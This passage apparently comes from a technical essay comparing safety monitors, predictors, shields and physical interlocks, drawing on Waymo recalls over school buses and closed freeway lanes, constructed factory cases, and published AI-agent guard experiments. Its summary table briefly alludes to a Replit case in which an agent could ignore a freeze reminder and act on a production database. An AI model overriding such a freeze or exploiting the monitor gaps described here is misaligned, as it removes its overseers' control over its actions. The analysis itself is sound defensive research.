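Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. The driving software has features that keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. After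 that, the software in some cars calculated that they were blocking the bus they had stopped for, and the cars moved on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The bus's signals hadn't changed in these cases. Only the car's prediction about the bus had. A suitable rule ignores that prediction:

```
G(pass_bus → (not arm_out and not O[0,2s] lamp_lit))
```

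The rule uses the operator O because the lamps flash, so a single image of a dark lamp doesn't show that the lights are off. Two seconds without a lit lamp probably do. The rest of the rule is an if-statement about the present. A monitor would have had plenty of time to apply the rule, because the cars had already stopped or nearly stopped. The first car known to have the fault slowed to 5 mph before it drove on.

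Waymo's cars had a comparable check, since they recognized the buses and began to yield, but another feature overrode it. The recall report doesn't describe a separate monitor that could have kept the car stopped. Waymo's remedy is much like the rule above, since the updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying put.

A Markov chain learned from drives before the August release would have given no warning, because the cars did not yet have the fault. In this incident, a guess about what the bus was about to do outweighed its stop signals, which is also a reason to let a predictor add warnings but never cancel a rule.

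A shield would have kept the car where it was, but it could not have resolved the conflict between rules if an ambulance had come up behind the car. One rule requires the car to stay put for the bus, and another requires it to clear the way for emergency vehicles. There may be no action that satisfies both, so an engineer has to rank them beforehand.

### A wrong answer from a person

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but they continued to pass stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after that date. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

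One of the later incidents had a different mechanism. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There were no crash injuries, and in March 2026 the board was still determining the cause.

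Here the car did request a check, but the check gave the wrong result. If the labelling function accepts the person's answer, `arm_out` and `lamp_lit` are both false, and the monitor permits the car to pass. A predictor or a shield that uses the same labels would also permit it.

The outcome could have been different if the rule had required both the person and the car's cameras to confirm that the signals were off. The car would then have waited if its cameras had detected the arms or given an inconclusive result. A shield that lists every possible state can also make the car wait when an answer is unconfirmed. With either approach, the car would sometimes wait behind a parked bus with no signals on until someone checked again.

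A much simpler restriction would have been to stop driving at the times when pupils usually get on and off buses. A letter citing 19 incidents had requested this, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Enforcing the restriction requires only a clock, so the car doesn't have to recognize a bus. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. while pupils were boarding, so the restriction would probably have prevented it, but it would also have cancelled every other ride at those times.

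### An officer who disappears from view

A related Waymo recall shows more clearly what memory can add. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Suppose the officer had signalled the car to stop. Two possible rules for an intersection under an officer's control are:

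```
G(drive_on → not stop_signal)
G(drive_on → ((not stop_signal) S go_signal))
```

When a truck hides the officer, `stop_signal` becomes false because the car no longer detects the signal. The upper rule then lets the car drive on, while the lower rule keeps it waiting until the officer signals it to go. A programmer could get the lower rule's result by storing the officer's last signal, but either way the software has to remember something it can no longer detect.

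### Entering a closed freeway lane

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction closures several times in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the main record of the spring incidents. Details of the autumn incidents come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and from KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
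|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs | Freeway restrictions and better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane | Freeway restrictions, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame | California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide |

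Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three days later its cars drove into lanes marked with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

In these cases, the fact that changed was whether a lane l was open. The basic rule is again an if-statement, `G(enter(l) → not closed(l))`. For a planned closure, a database can supply `closed(l)` before the car gets there. For other closures, the car has to recognize signs and cones, and a gap between two cones may look like an open lane. A rule with memory handles the gap better:

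```
G(enter(l) → ((not cone_seen(l)) S confirmed_open(l)))
```

Once the car recognizes one cone, the lane stays off limits until there is evidence that it is open again, such as a sign marking the end of the construction zone. This rule might have stopped the cars that drove between cones in May, but only if they had linked at least one earlier cone to the closed lane. Waymo attributed those entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. A monitor can help with the first problem, but if the car never recognized the zone, `cone_seen` would have stayed false and the monitor would not have triggered.

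The car also has to recognize a closure early enough. At 65 mph, it covers 29 metres per second and needs about 105 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If it recognizes a closure 150 metres ahead, it has about 1.5 seconds to decide before it must brake, which is ample for a monitor. If it recognizes the closure at 100 metres, it can no longer stop in time, though it may still be able to stay in an open lane.

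These entries would have been difficult to predict from recorded drives. A fleet of more than 4,000 cars had 11 in 40 days, so a chain learned from 30 drives would almost certainly contain none. A forecast of the distance to the closure could give a few seconds' warning, but it also works only if the car has the closure's location.

A shield could do more than the monitor if the car has a reason to swerve. It would make the car slow down early enough to brake in its own lane, so that entering the closed lane is never the only way to avoid a crash. But on a busy freeway, other drivers can cut in at any moment, and a shield that guards against every possible cut-in may hardly let the car drive.

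By the autumn, Waymo had comparable checks. The June software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, which resembles how a shield responds when several states are possible. Cars still entered construction zones in November. For now, Waymo keeps its cars off freeways. This prevents entries into freeway construction zones without having to recognize them, but it also rules out all freeway trips.

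### A person behind the conveyor motor

In the first constructed case, a worker is kneeling behind the conveyor motor, as in run B. R2 blocks the start because the gate has opened since the last clearance, but a check of the current state permits the start.

A predictor would probably permit the start too. If somebody stays behind the motor after one gate opening in 10,000, even an accurate chain gives a probability of 0.9999 that the start is safe, which is above a threshold of 0.9. A shield that tracks the belief support blocks the start, but only if the engineer has included the hiding place in its model.

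A physical interlock can do the same job without software. Suppose the belt has power only while all the keys are in a panel outside the fence, and everybody who enters must carry a key with them. While the worker is behind the motor, one key is missing, so the belt can't start. The missing key replaces the bit that R2 stores. The interlock also causes fewer false alarms, because the belt can run again as soon as the last person returns their key, whereas R2 blocks every start until somebody presses the button. The keys fail if a second worker follows the first through the open gate without taking one. R2 still blocks the start in that case, so a factory could sensibly use both.

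### A gas that no sensor detects

In the other constructed case, the maintenance agent turns the factory hall's airflow down to a tenth every evening to save energy. One evening, a contractor is working there with a faulty gas heater that gives off carbon monoxide, a toxic gas without colour or smell. The hall has no carbon monoxide detector, and no proposition refers to the gas.

If the air mixes well, the concentration eventually settles at the rate of emission divided by the airflow. With 2 litres of carbon monoxide a minute and invented but plausible airflows, this gives:

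| Airflow | Litres of air per minute | Final concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100,000 | 20 parts per million |
| Half | 50,000 | 40 parts per million |
| A tenth | 10,000 | 200 parts per million |

The US workplace limit is an average of 50 parts per million over eight hours. In a hall of 1,000 cubic metres, the concentration would rise from 20 to 50 about 18 minutes after the agent turned the airflow down. Even a slow monitor would have time to react, and the formula would be simple:

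```
G(vents_low → not gas_high)
```

Nobody has written a rule that blocks the agent when `gas_high` is true, and such a rule would have no effect without a gas detector, because `gas_high` would never become true. A rule that requires evidence of safety, such as a recent normal gas reading, would block the agent every evening until somebody installed a detector. This would expose the missing sensor, but somebody would have to think of the gas hazard before writing the rule.

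As with the solvent vapour in the conveyor cell, a monitor, a predictor and a shield would each give the same output it would give on a harmless evening, so an operator would have no sign that anything was wrong.

A mechanical stop that prevents the airflow from falling below half would keep the concentration at 40 parts per million. It works against many gases, including ones nobody has considered, as long as the source is weak enough. The factory spends more on heating and electricity every night as a result.

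### The cases side by side

The table gives the likely effect of each approach, based on analysis. Each entry assumes that the engineer had already written the relevant rule, except in the gas case, where nobody had written one.

| Case | Plain state check | Temporal monitor | Predictor | Shield | Interlock or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Blocks, if a freeze flag exists | Blocks, if the freeze is in the trace | Reminder that the agent may ignore | Blocks, and can require a backup | Prevents it: no production password |
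| School bus, autumn 2025 | Blocks | Blocks, and handles flashing lamps better | No warning from old recordings | Blocks | Prevents it during restricted hours |
| School bus, January 2026 | Misses it if the wrong answer counts | Same | No warning | Blocks only if it doubts the answer | Probably prevents it: no driving at boarding times |
| Closed freeway lane | Blocks, if the car recognizes the closure | Also remembers earlier cones | Little or no warning | Blocks recognized closures, and slows earlier | Prevents it: no freeway driving |
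| Person behind the motor | Misses it | Blocks | No warning at usual thresholds | Blocks, if the model includes the hiding place | Prevents it, if everybody takes a key |
| Unmodelled gas | Misses it | Misses it | No warning | Misses it | Minimum airflow keeps this leak below the limit |

The last column looks best partly because it includes restrictions chosen with knowledge of the incident. Nobody could apply every such restriction in advance, because a car that avoided freeways, school hours and every other situation that might be dangerous could never drive.

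### When a simpler safeguard is enough

A plain state check works as well as temporal logic when software can read the fact that determines whether an action is safe at the moment of action, and that fact can't change before the action ends. A freeze flag meets both conditions if the database checks it as part of each write. A list of planned lane closures nearly meets them, but a road crew may start early.

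Temporal logic helps when an action's safety depends on an earlier fact that the current readings don't show, as in the cases of the hidden officer, the gap between cones and the closed gate. Each case requires storing only one value, so a hand-coded flag would work as well as a formula.

A physical interlock is preferable when the fact can change after the check, when the harm is irreversible, or when the labels are unreliable. It suits the conveyor for the first two reasons. But interlocks are imprecise. A lock on the gate doesn't distinguish a worker from a cat, and removing the production password stops the agent from making good changes as well as bad ones. An interlock also has to be in place before the incident, and adding a rule to software is often cheaper than rebuilding a machine.

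These safeguards can be combined. For the conveyor, an interlock could cut the power when somebody opens the gate, while a monitor checks the history before each start. If the monitor receives a wrong label, the interlock still works.

### What the approaches cost

The experiments described earlier give some idea of the costs, but they don't allow a ranking.

| Cost | Monitor | Predictor | Shield |
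|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules and labels | 37 rules for customer-service policies (ContrAgent) | 200 to 250 lines of code to define states (ProbGuard) | Translating a manual into formulas (MENTOR) |
| Building a model | None for a basic monitor | 30 recorded runs per household task, too few for a firm guarantee (ProbGuard) | Up to 4,601 seconds of computing for divided shields (Carr and colleagues) |
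| Delay at each decision | 0.16 milliseconds per tool call (ContrAgent) | 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains (ProbGuard), or 15 extra model actions (TRAC) | Up to two minutes allowed for a solver check (Agent-C) |
| False alarms | 24.0% of benign banking runs (Kekatos and colleagues) | 0% to 100% of safe drives, depending on the threshold (ProbGuard) | Many unnecessary interventions when observations arrive late (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) |
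| Effect on completed tasks | Not measured on replayed runs (Kekatos and colleagues) | Fell from 59% to 10% at the strictest stopping threshold (ProbGuard) | Rose from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B in the shop tasks (Agent-C) |

The delays include different work. ContrAgent reads tool calls, which arrive as text, whereas a camera-based monitor first needs a vision model to produce its labels. MENTOR's long preparation happens before the agent starts, while TRAC spends time on predictions at every step.

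False-alarm rates are just as hard to compare. HomeGuard, the vision safeguard, flagged 13.1% of safe scenes, with one check per scene, while the banking monitor's 24.0% rate is for a whole run. If a chore requires ten checks and the errors are independent, a rate of 13.1% per check gives at least one false alarm in about 75% of safe runs.

Completion figures also depend on how researchers count successes. MENTOR's main score requires five successful runs out of five. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 59% on that measure if its runs were independent. Agent-C's result is an average over runs that must also follow the rules. The agents also differ, and a weak agent's completion rate may rise because of the shield's advice, rather than because shields hinder task completion less than predictors do.

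A fair comparison would run a monitor, a predictor and a shield on the same agent and tasks with the same labels, and count the false alarms in each run. It would also include the plain check and the interlock, which most of these experiments leave out. Without them, an engineer can't tell how much of a method's benefit comes from temporal logic and how much from having any check at all.

The Waymo records also show how long it takes to repair a fault, which laboratory tests don't measure. For the school buses, eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the software update. After the freeway entries in May, Waymo restricted freeway driving for about five weeks, and the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. A separate rule might be quicker to change than the driving software, but somebody would still have to test it on the road, including in all the situations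 where it should let the car proceed.
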